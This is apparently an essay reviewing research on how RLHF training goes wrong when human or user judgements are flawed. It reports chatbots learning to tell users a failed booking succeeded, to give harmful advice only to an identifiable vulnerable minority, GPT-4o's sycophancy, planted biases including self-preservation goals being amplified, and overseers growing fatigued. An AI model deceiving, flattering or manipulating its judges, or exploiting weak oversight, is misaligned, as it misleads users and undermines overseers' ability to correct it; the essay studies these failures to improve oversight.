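Correctness barely improved after RLHF. The story model learned to invent more convincing evidence for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so their mistakes were not due to less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were responsible.

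Later work casts doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut each story to a short opening passage. They estimate that this passage was too short to determine the answer to 86–88% of the questions. The reward model was not given any of the story. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

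They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they kept the newer model but cut the story again, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with people. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not test how much this affected the results.

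Wen and colleagues responded in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a second version of the critique. They said that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates judges who have no time to read it. The second point is reasonable, because the reader of the drug summaries hasn't read the trials either. But the model that writes her summaries has read the trials. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing better, so the original experiment probably exaggerates the effect.

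The corrected experiment has the opposite limitation, because its reward model could check the answers against the story. Neither version tested a model that can find the truth but is trained by a judge who can't check it, which is the case that matters most for tasks beyond human scale.

### Feedback from users

A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, but users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model learns from users' approval. They trained a small, safety-trained chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

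In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the users could not see the error. The chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In a setting resembling therapy, it learned to encourage people who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those simulated users rewarded encouragement. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to play down the risks of harmful habits users were considering.

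Few real users would reward all of this, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only a minority of users who did. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave harmful advice only to them. Sensible advice still earned approval from the other 98%, so the chatbot got the most reward by treating the two groups differently. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the chatbot and the original model.

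The defences worked poorly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot began talking users out of travelling instead.

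Williams and colleagues did not study real users, and they acknowledge that the setting about harmful habits was unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. Micah Carroll worked on both this study and the critique of Wen and colleagues. There, he and his co-authors accept that training on user feedback has already caused such problems in a real product, but they consider feedback from paid raters importantly different.

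### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. Lambert's lecture includes a conversation in which a user claimed to be both a god and a prophet, and the model praised the idea as powerful.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the causes.

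Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But none of the tests required for release measured flattery, and the new reward used the same kind of approval that these users gave. This is a circularity of standard, because users' liking for agreeable answers affected both the training and the check on it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Others worried about its tone, though their testing did not explicitly cover flattery. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

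On Sunday 27 April, after seeing how the model behaved in use, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In May it said it was adding tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behavioural problems, even when the metrics looked good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

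The case supports both sides. Training exploited a weakness in users' judgement that the company's measurements missed, but human judgement also caught the problem, first in testing and then within days of release. But this flattery was unusually easy to see, and a chatbot that flattered only 2% of its users might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Lambert describes another case from the same month. Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model in Chatbot Arena, a public contest in which visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. That version wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji, and it ranked second. The version Meta released to the public was later ranked far lower. The developer did the optimising in this case, but the voters' tastes were just as open to exploitation.

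### When the better answer carries a bias

Training can go wrong even when the judge always picks the better answer. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, point out that the model being trained writes the answers that people compare, and that a comparison records which answer won but not why. If the model's better answers share some unwanted feature, the comparisons will favour that feature too.

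For example, a model might have learned to summarise clinical trials carefully mostly from drug companies' reports. Its careful summaries would then tend to promote the companies' products, while its careless ones would not. A person judging the summaries would choose the careful ones for good reasons, but training would reinforce both the care and the promotion.

To test the mechanism, Hahm and colleagues built a model with this fault. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer requests containing "can you" with either a helpful response that kept mentioning "AI" or a poor and sometimes dangerous one that didn't. Another model, GPT-4.1, then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 requests by how helpful and harmless they were. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-ranked answers to each request for training.

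In 41.2% of the pairs, only the winning answer mentioned AI, while in 0.12% only the losing answer did. Twenty people who judged answers to 1,000 requests produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% against 1.3%. But when two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings, which were mostly sound, learned the opposite preference and chose the answer with "AI" 76.9% of the time.

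Before RLHF, 19.4% of the model's answers to a varied set of requests mentioned AI. Afterwards, practically all of them did, whether the training used reinforcement learning against the reward model or direct preference optimisation, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Best-of-16 sampling raised the share from 20% to 60%.

In another version, there were no trigger words, and the model could give either of the same two kinds of answer to any request. The results nearly match the arithmetic in the opening example. 54.6% of single answers didn't mention AI, so if the reward model always scored answers that mentioned it above those that didn't, the chance of picking one that did from n answers would be 1 − 0.546ⁿ.

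| Answers sampled | Share mentioning AI | Share if the biased answer always won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 97.2% | 99.99% |

Hahm and colleagues found the same fault with biases other than the one harmless word. They trained other models to link good answers with sexism, populism, praise for brands such as Nike, or goals such as the model's own preservation. Best-of-n sampling amplified all nine biases they tried.

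Further experiments separated the possible causes. When the biased answers were only slightly better than the rest, sampling 16 answers still raised the share of biased ones from 11.0% to 33.2%. The share did not rise when the two kinds were about equally good. Reward models from other developers, which were not biased toward the word "AI", also amplified it because the answers containing it were better. The biased comparisons also affected ordinary models without the fault, though less strongly. Mentions of AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in another. In a separate test, biasing 5% of a normal set of comparisons in this way was enough to produce the effect.

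### What the remedies cost

Hahm and colleagues tried three reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features. InfoRM limits how much information about an answer the reward model can use. WARM averages the internal settings of several reward models. RRM rearranges the training data so that the reward model learns to separate how well an answer fits the request from unrelated features. The win rate below is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, so 50% means no improvement.

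| Remedy, with reinforcement learning | Highest share of biased answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| WARM | 100% | above 90% |

The two methods that limited the bias also lost most of the improvement in quality. With best-of-n sampling, bias and quality rose together under all three.

The researchers also tried to detect the fault by checking whether a model's answers to a request fell into two separate groups, one with much higher rewards. The check flagged 50 of 200 requests for the faulty model and two for an ordinary one. It often flagged requests containing "can you", so it could help find an unknown trigger. But its false positive rate was 56%, too high for practical use.

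A more direct remedy would be to have people compare answers that are equally good and differ only in the feature that triggers the bias. GPT-4.1's bias against the word "AI" would then have counted against it. But someone would first have to suspect the bias, and nobody would think to test for a word that tended to appear in good answers.

These experiments show that the mechanism works, but they don't show that it is common. The researchers created the link between quality and bias, and in the main experiments the unbiased answers were extremely bad. Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether such links arise in ordinary training. The result with slightly better answers makes the problem more plausible in ordinary training, since even a weak link could do harm.

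### Errors that do no harm

Many mistakes in a reward have little effect, and some speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out why by tracking which outputs become more probable during training. In the simplest case, each possible output has an internal score that determines its probability, and training changes that score at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V)

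where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the average reward. An output gains quickly if it is already common and its reward is above average.

Suppose a model writes an excellent drug summary 1% of the time, a passable one 30% of the time and a useless one otherwise, with correct rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. The excellent summary's score then grows at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, and the passable summary's at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372, about 26 times as fast. Training first makes the model write passable summaries, and it may keep writing them for a long time.

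If a harsh judge wrongly gives the passable summary −1 as well, the average falls to −0.98. The excellent summary's score now grows at 0.020 while the passable one's slowly falls, so training moves directly towards the excellent summary. Shang and colleagues prove that such a mistake can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best output is rare enough at the start.

Other mistakes are merely harmless. If an output's reward is wrong but still below average, training will generally make that output rarer anyway. Mistakes about very improbable outputs also have little effect, although the guarantee weakens the longer training lasts. To keep the policy within a distance ε of the one that correct rewards would produce, the mistaken outputs must start with a total probability of at most

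2ε / (Δ × e^(10B²T))

where Δ is the size of the largest mistake, B depends on how the model represents its outputs and T is the length of training. If B is 1, adding one unit to T means that the mistaken outputs must be about 22,000 times rarer for the guarantee to hold. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, so training may be safe well beyond it. But it gives little comfort to anyone who expects to optimise hard.

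The proofs use a much simpler learner than a language model, with a single prompt and exact calculations in place of samples. Experiments with real models partly support their conclusions. In one experiment, a model's answers had to meet two constraints, and at first they met one much more often than the other. Giving half the reward for each constraint could leave the model meeting only the easier one, while rewarding it only for meeting both could teach it both. When the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, both schemes tended to work.

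Shang and colleagues also used their theory to improve the usual test of a reward model, which counts how often it ranks outputs correctly. Their version ignores wrong rankings that probably do no harm. It was usually better than the usual test at predicting which of 13 reward models would produce the best language model, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Nobody can yet reliably predict which of a judge's mistakes training will exploit.

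The theory does show that the mistakes to worry about are those that overrate bad outputs common enough for training to find, as happened in the experiments with people and users. The helpful mistakes underrate mediocre work. Even if the best summary still scores higher, training can get stuck on a bad summary that is common and gets a middling reward, just as it did on the passable one.

### Whether fresh judgements keep up

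Exploitation makes mistakes easier to notice. In the opening example, wrong summaries make up 1% of results before the search and 63% afterwards. A reviewer who reads ten of these later results is almost certain to see one. If she can recognise the problem, she can mark the summary down, and developers can retrain the reward model on her comparisons. This is why many developers collect fresh feedback as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did with Pong in 2017.

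There is little evidence on how well this works over many rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) knew of no earlier systematic study of the question when they wrote *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Hahm and colleagues tried five rounds with their faulty model, adding comparisons on 2,560 new requests each time. The bias grew as fast as before in the second and third rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and far less in the fifth.

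After the first round, almost all of the best model's answers mentioned AI, so both answers in a new pair usually did, and comparing them no longer rewarded the word. As these pairs accumulated, they diluted the earlier ones, so the improvement did not depend on anyone noticing the bias. Quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round, so fresh feedback had much the same drawback as the special reward models.

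New feedback doesn't help when the judge would approve the same wrong answer again, as many readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment presumably would have. It also works badly if the exploit stays rare, because a chatbot that misleads 2% of its users never produces enough bad answers to alert a reviewer.

Developers can also limit the search. Taking the best of ten summaries instead of 100 reduces the chance of a wrong one from 63% to 9.6%. Lambert describes the penalty for drifting from the starting model as the main tool in practice. But a weaker search also finds fewer excellent summaries, so how much developers can safely gain from training depends on how quickly the judge improves.

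### Counting the errors that get through

A convincing experiment would combine features that existing experiments have tested separately. The model would have enough information to find the right answer, the judges would be people without the time or knowledge to check it fully, and the researchers would hold correct answers that neither the model nor the judges had seen. Training would continue for many rounds under increasing optimization pressure, and the judges would spend the same number of hours giving new feedback in each round. Some judges would be easier to mislead than others, and some groups of judges would have help from decomposition or debate.

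The most useful measure would be the share of all outputs that are wrong and approved. The share of *wrong* outputs that people approve can be misleading on its own. If 40% of a model's outputs are wrong and judges approve 30% of those, 12% of all outputs are undetected errors. If training reduces wrong outputs to 10% but judges approve 60% of them, undetected errors fall to 6% of all outputs, even though judges approve wrong outputs twice as often. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, both shares would have risen, because correctness hardly changed.

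If the share of undetected errors kept falling as optimisation pressure increased, judges would be correcting their mistakes faster than the model learned to exploit them. If the share fell and then rose while approval kept rising, the turning point would show how much optimisation that amount of judging can support. Researchers would need to report results separately for the judges who were easiest to mislead, since an average could hide the fact that a model had learned to target them.

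The experiment would not show how often unwanted features accompany good answers in ordinary models. To find out, researchers could sort answers from models that have not yet undergone RLHF by quality, and look for brands, political opinions or goals that appear more often in the better ones. They could then check whether RLHF amplifies these links. Hahm and colleagues have already shown what happens when such a link exists, so this survey would be cheaper than the experiment and could begin with public models.

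## Does the judge stay independent of the system?

Many remedies for a judge's mistakes involve help from an AI model. The model can point out errors she would have missed, but she may also come to accept the model's errors. If the model is the system being trained, or tends to make the same mistakes as that system, her approval reinforces those mistakes. This circularity of assistance may not show up in her overall accuracy.

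Suppose the reader of the drug summaries and a model each judge the same 100 claims, and the model is right about 70 of them. Working alone, she is right about 50 of the claims that the model gets right and 15 of the 30 that it gets wrong, or 65 in total. After seeing the model's opinions, she is right about 60 of the claims it gets right and 5 of those it gets wrong, which is still 65. Her accuracy hasn't changed, but she now corrects a third as many of the model's errors. In general,

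accuracy = P(model right) × accuracy where the model is right + P(model wrong) × accuracy where the model is wrong

For training, the judge's accuracy matters most where the model is wrong, because training can correct those errors only if the judge disagrees with the model. When the model is already right, it learns little from the judge's agreement.

### Help that spreads the helper's errors

Shi and colleagues measured these two kinds of accuracy separately on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The items included factual questions, plans for household robots, and conversations in which a chatbot might be lying. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. At least three people judged each item under each condition, and the researchers used the most common answer as the group's answer.

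They tried two kinds of help. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order and without showing its confidence in each. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash chose the subtasks and suggested answers where it was confident. This was a revised version of the delegation method that had failed badly at spotting deception. The table compares people's accuracy with and without help.

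| Measure | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Share of all items where people were right and the model wrong | 12.7% → 7.1% | 13.2% → 8.0% |

The reduced shares in the last row follow from the other figures. They mean that people could correct Sonnet's answers on about 500 items without help but on only about 280 with help.

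In one conversation, a chatbot told a user that an eating disorder was statistically less likely for someone of their demographic, an answer that assumed the user was male. When asked about the user's gender, it claimed to have no information. All three people working alone recognised this as deceptive. Two of the three people who saw Sonnet's suggestions chose the wrong answer, even though the suggestions included the correct one. Across the dataset of possible lies, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another of its candidates was right, people who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time.

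Unaided people and Sonnet made different enough mistakes that someone who always knew which of them to trust would have scored 78.0%, against 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But nobody has a reliable way to know. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources of answers, and even with the best selection rule for each, the results averaged 0.3 points below using the better of the two sources alone.

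Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison is observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies and can't confirm from their records that people were randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also scored people against answers the models gave separately, not against the advice each person saw. On some factual questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting. The same pattern appeared with both kinds of help, so a chance difference between groups is a less likely explanation, though still possible.

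### Help that leaves out the verdict

Some help avoids this problem. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check facts in sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided people. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%.

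The researchers then showed different groups of people different parts of the fact-checker's work. On the uncertain sentences, where its verdict was right, people who saw only its search results and selected quotations scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. Where its verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided people, scoring 64.0% compared with 61.5%. People who also saw its reasoning and verdict scored as high as 86% where it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong. A version that argued for both verdicts neither helped nor hurt.

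When the fact-checker was confident, its verdict was used. Otherwise, people who had its evidence decided by majority vote. This method was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% when the people voted without AI help, which is good evidence that such help can improve a training signal. The quotations were real passages from web pages, so people could check something besides the model's opinion, as they could with the verified quotations in the debate experiments. But for many judgements about how to weigh forty drug trials, there is no such passage to quote.

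Finding more errors doesn't guarantee that a person and an AI will do better together either. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for bugs in code, improved individual reviewers' work, but a reviewer with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking records of an AI agent's work. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

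### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

A judge can also change over months of work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge on what she called the irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work or follows what is happening, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when the machine fails.

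Suppose an AI agent manages a company's files and asks a person to approve each important step. Most steps are fine, so she begins to approve them without reading closely, which is called approval fatigue. She also does less of the work herself, so she gradually loses the skill to recognise a bad step. Automation bias makes this worse because it leads people to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and so does anchoring, which pulls their judgement towards an answer they have already seen.

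Mitchell and colleagues then connect this to training. Suppose that when alert, the judge approves 90% of sound plans and 20% of unsound ones, however they are written. When tired, she approves 90% of clearly written plans and 50% of the rest, whether they are sound or not. A model trained on her alert approvals can raise its approval rate by 70 percentage points by replacing an unsound plan with a sound one. For a model trained on her tired approvals, that change gains nothing, while writing more clearly gains 40 points. The second model's smooth summaries then give her even less reason to look closely, and the cycle repeats.

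Researchers have measured some links in this chain. Evidence of automation bias is long-standing, and the results from Jain and colleagues are consistent with it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a finding by Dhanorkar and colleagues that experienced programmers assume code is correct if it passes its tests and treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. The evidence for lasting skill loss is less direct. It includes early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but these don't measure whether people can oversee an agent. Much of the evidence for approval fatigue comes from users' own accounts.

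Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop in which approvals from tired people make training worse, but they do not report an experiment that trained a model on such approvals. The loop is still plausible, because experiments with simulated users have shown that models can learn to exploit careless or mistaken approval.

Practice can also improve a judge. Between the first and last rounds of the fact-checking experiments, the accuracy of unaided people from the same pool rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Jain and colleagues found that evidence that had helped earlier no longer did, and that showing the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate than they were when working alone. These people worked in sessions of a few hours and often checked facts without help, so the result doesn't rule out skill loss in someone who approves an agent's work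 all day. But it suggests that the amount of unaided practice matters, and that developers need to keep testing whether the help they give judges is useful.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, often when a long plan is already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents improve. These are reasons adaptation might fail, but only studies that follow the same people over a long period can show whether it does.

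### When people like being influenced

A system can influence its judge without tiring them or eroding their skill. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how flattering advice affects people in two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants read about a personal dispute in which most people thought the narrator was in the wrong. They then saw an AI reply that either supported the narrator or did not, and answered questions from the narrator's point of view. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

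| Effect of flattering replies, compared with other replies | Written dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |

People also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Its replies both changed their judgement of the dispute and earned better ratings. Training on those ratings would create a circularity of influence, because the model would be rewarded for replies that change its raters' judgement. The experiments measured intentions after a single exchange and did not check whether people later apologised. Cheng and colleagues published an expanded version in *Science* in 2026, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They also found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people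 did.

Ratings from actual use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

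In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. But it was well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own. Those signs often included regret. Some users had sent messages written by Claude to partners or relatives and then said that the words didn't sound like them. Approval therefore seems to fall once people recognise the harm, which people with a new false belief usually don't.

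Sharma and colleagues can't say how the same users would have rated different replies, and people who leave ratings may not be typical. The classifier also makes mistakes. In a separate test, they sampled up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts and picked the one that a standard reward model scored highest. This didn't change the share of harmful replies much. Raw approval from users may therefore be a worse signal than the reward models developers train, although this reward model didn't reliably discourage the harm either.

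### Which version of the person should judge

The user approved of the message when she sent it but later regretted it. She may have changed her mind, perhaps because of the system, but most training methods assume that her preferences are fixed, so one of these judgements must be a mistake. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which judgement a system should follow when a person's preferences change.

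They describe a person's outlook at time t as θₜ, which includes her beliefs, preferences and emotions. The same action can have a different reward under each outlook, and the system's actions can change which outlook comes next. If the system tries to please whoever the person is at each moment, it maximises

R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + …

where aₜ is the action at time t.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, and seeing them makes him a believer. Bob values the first round at −100, but once he believes, he values each further round at +100. If showing him nothing is worth 0, three rounds are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system makes him a believer. Bob now wants never to see such material, even if he became a believer, but as a believer he would always want to see it, even if he stopped believing, so no course of action is best by both standards.

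Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person whose outlook can change only once. If she would be more satisfied on average after the change than the system could make her without it, a system that maximises her satisfaction as measured at each moment will change her, provided it plans far enough ahead. Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but can create others. A recommender that considers only the next click is rewarded for showing clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can account for the resulting loss of users' trust.

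They compare eight answers to the question of who should judge:

| Whose judgement counts | What the choice permits or costs |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Changing her into someone easier to please |
| The person at the end | Any influence that her final self approves of |
| The person at the start | Holding her to views she might have outgrown |
| The person she would have become without the system | Some unwanted influence, and no credit for helping her develop further |
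| The person at each moment, if the system leaves her development unchanged | Very little action, and often none |
| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait and other quick influence, and weaker performance |
| One version chosen as correct | Whatever that version wants, once somebody has chosen it |
| Every version, each of which must be at least as well off as without the system | Only actions with no losers, which may mean doing nothing |

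Even a system that is rewarded for meeting a person's original wishes can still influence that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original wishes pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he is.

RLHF for language models seems to resemble letting the final self judge, because raters compare answers after reading them, when the answers may already have persuaded them. Christiano's approval-directed agent, Arthur, avoids this by relying on Hugh's judgement before the action affects Hugh. But if Hugh has already become a conspiracy theorist, Arthur will follow the judgement he has now.

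We can't tell from the rewards alone whether a change in what someone wants is bad. Suppose Bob hates practising the piano at first but would come to love it. His rewards could be the same as in the conspiracy example, yet many people would be glad that someone had encouraged him. Carroll and colleagues argue that a system's designers have to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate, or accept a system that does very little. The inference methods that protect against a riggable learning process don't remove this choice, because they need a fixed fact about what the person wants.

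Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that the system knows every version's preferences and how its actions would change them. Real systems would have to estimate both. The researchers point out that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since the choice remains even with complete knowledge. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of how to treat someone whose preferences change.

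### Keeping some judgement separate

One proposed safeguard is for the judge to record her own answer before seeing the model's. Jain and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar steps reduced over-reliance on AI advice. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users may dislike systems that make them do this. Shi and colleagues recommend testing the safeguard on answers about which the model is confidently wrong. Even if the judge later changes her mind, her first answer lets developers see how often she replaced a correct answer with a wrong one after seeing the model's.

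Developers can also keep a group of judges who rate items without seeing the model's help. Shi and colleagues could detect the loss of useful corrections only because they had unaided judgements of the same items. A second model is a weaker substitute because its results are more closely tied to the first model's. On their test items, the correlation between the two models' results was 0.60, compared with about 0.41 between each model and unaided people. But the unaided groups missed nearly two-thirds of the items that the models got wrong, so they are better suited to detecting a loss of independence than to supplying all the correct answers. On tasks beyond human scale, they may not be able to judge at all.

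Rotation would move people between tasks, or between aided and unaided versions of the same task, so that they keep practising. Mitchell and colleagues also propose breaks, regular work without AI, and a rule that the person who approves an agent's work shouldn't benefit from approving it. They base these measures on research into fatigue and automation in other settings, and call for tests with AI agents. The fact-checkers' improvement gives some indirect support for regular unaided practice.

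A more direct check is to plant errors in the system's work and see whether the judge notices them. This measures her accuracy when the system is wrong, which her overall accuracy doesn't show. If she starts missing more planted errors, her employer can give her a break or retrain her. But judges may learn to recognise planted errors while still missing real ones. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use the records of these checks to monitor workers for other purposes.

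### A trial that follows the judges

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on human oversight is either controlled studies of fairly artificial checking tasks or conceptual arguments. To settle whether judges stay independent, researchers would need to follow people doing realistic work for months. They would randomly assign some to work unaided, some to see only evidence, some to see the model's verdict, and some to see the verdict only after committing to an answer. Every few weeks, everyone would judge new items without help, to show whether their own skill had changed.

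The main result would be the judges' accuracy on items that the model got wrong. If the groups judged different items, the study would need about 1,400 such items per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 36.7% to 31.7%. If the model is wrong about a third of the time, that means roughly 4,000 items per group, about as many as Shi and colleagues used in total.

The researchers would then train copies of one model on each group's judgements and test them against correct answers that nobody in the trial had seen. Repeating this for several rounds, with each new model helping the next round of judges, would test the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe. If the aided judges kept correcting as many errors as the unaided ones, and their models became more accurate, the help would be improving the training signal. If the judges increasingly agreed with the model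 while its accuracy stalled, they would have lost the independence that made their approval useful.

Changes in preferences need a different test, because there may be no correct answer to compare them with. Before people use a system, researchers could ask them what they want, then ask again immediately afterwards and after several months without it. If people returned to their earlier preferences, that would suggest the system's influence was temporary. If they kept the new ones, someone would still have to decide whether the system had helped them learn what they valued or had changed their values.

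## Can people be wrong about their own values?

A person can learn what she values only if there is a right answer to find, which means she can also get it wrong. A programmer who thinks her code works can run it and find that it doesn't, but she has no such test for the belief that working eighty hours a week makes for a good life. She may think differently at sixty, but someone still has to decide whether the later judgement corrects the earlier one or merely replaces it.

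Many ratings mix the two kinds of judgement. A trial can measure how many strokes a drug prevents, but not how many prevented strokes would justify a serious bleed. Jain and colleagues could score people's fact-checking because careful raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. They suggest there may be no good way to get such labels for moral questions.

### A source that can be wrong

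In a December 2024 post, Jain and colleagues wrote that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human values, though their later paper says "human preferences" instead. A commenter objected that this is a convenient assumption for easy questions but fails on hard ones. People answer differently in different contexts, and someone may reject her own answer when asked to consider how she reached it. She might even trust an AI's way of deciding more than her own.

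Sophie Bridgers, who co-wrote the post, replied that people can misjudge their own values when they are rushed or poorly informed. She had meant that something counts as a human value only if people hold it. She suggested it would be better to say that people are by definition the source of information about human values, and the commenter agreed. But even the only source of information can be wrong. For example, the only witness to a car accident may be mistaken about who had the green light.

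They still disagreed about what to do. Bridgers wanted to improve people's judgement through deliberation, expert advice and help from AI. The commenter doubted that "more accurate" has a clear meaning when people's conclusions depend on what they happen to have read. He or she wanted systems to learn a notion of values that tolerates inconsistency. If a system could predict a committee's verdict, the committee would not have to meet. Bridgers answered that people would still have to check whether the system had learned the right thing. But what they should check it against depends on what makes a judgement about values correct.

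### If present judgement is the standard

On the simplest view, whatever someone judges good now is good by her own standard. She can be wrong about whether trams cost less than buses, but not about whether she prefers trams. A reward is then wrong only if it differs from her judgement, as when a reward model scores long summaries higher than she would. When training on approval, developers can detect this kind of error by asking her again and comparing her answers with the scores.

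Awkwardly, this view implies that if a system persuades her to enjoy flattery, her high ratings for flattery are correct from then on. Abram Demski has pointed out that a learner may well adopt this view on its own, because the theory that people's values are whatever their feedback indicates predicts the feedback very well. Under that theory, no feedback could count as manipulated in any sense that matters.

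The view also has trouble when someone's judgements conflict. Suppose she compares three designs for a city's transit system, and prefers whichever of two designs is better on at least two of these criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A | B | C |
| Comfort | B | C | A |
| Speed | C | A | B |

A person choosing among three options might prefer whichever of two is better on at least two of cost, speed and comfort. She prefers A to B because A is better on cost and speed, B to C because B is better on cost and comfort, and C to A because C is better on comfort and speed. Her preferences are circular even though she applied a sensible rule carefully.

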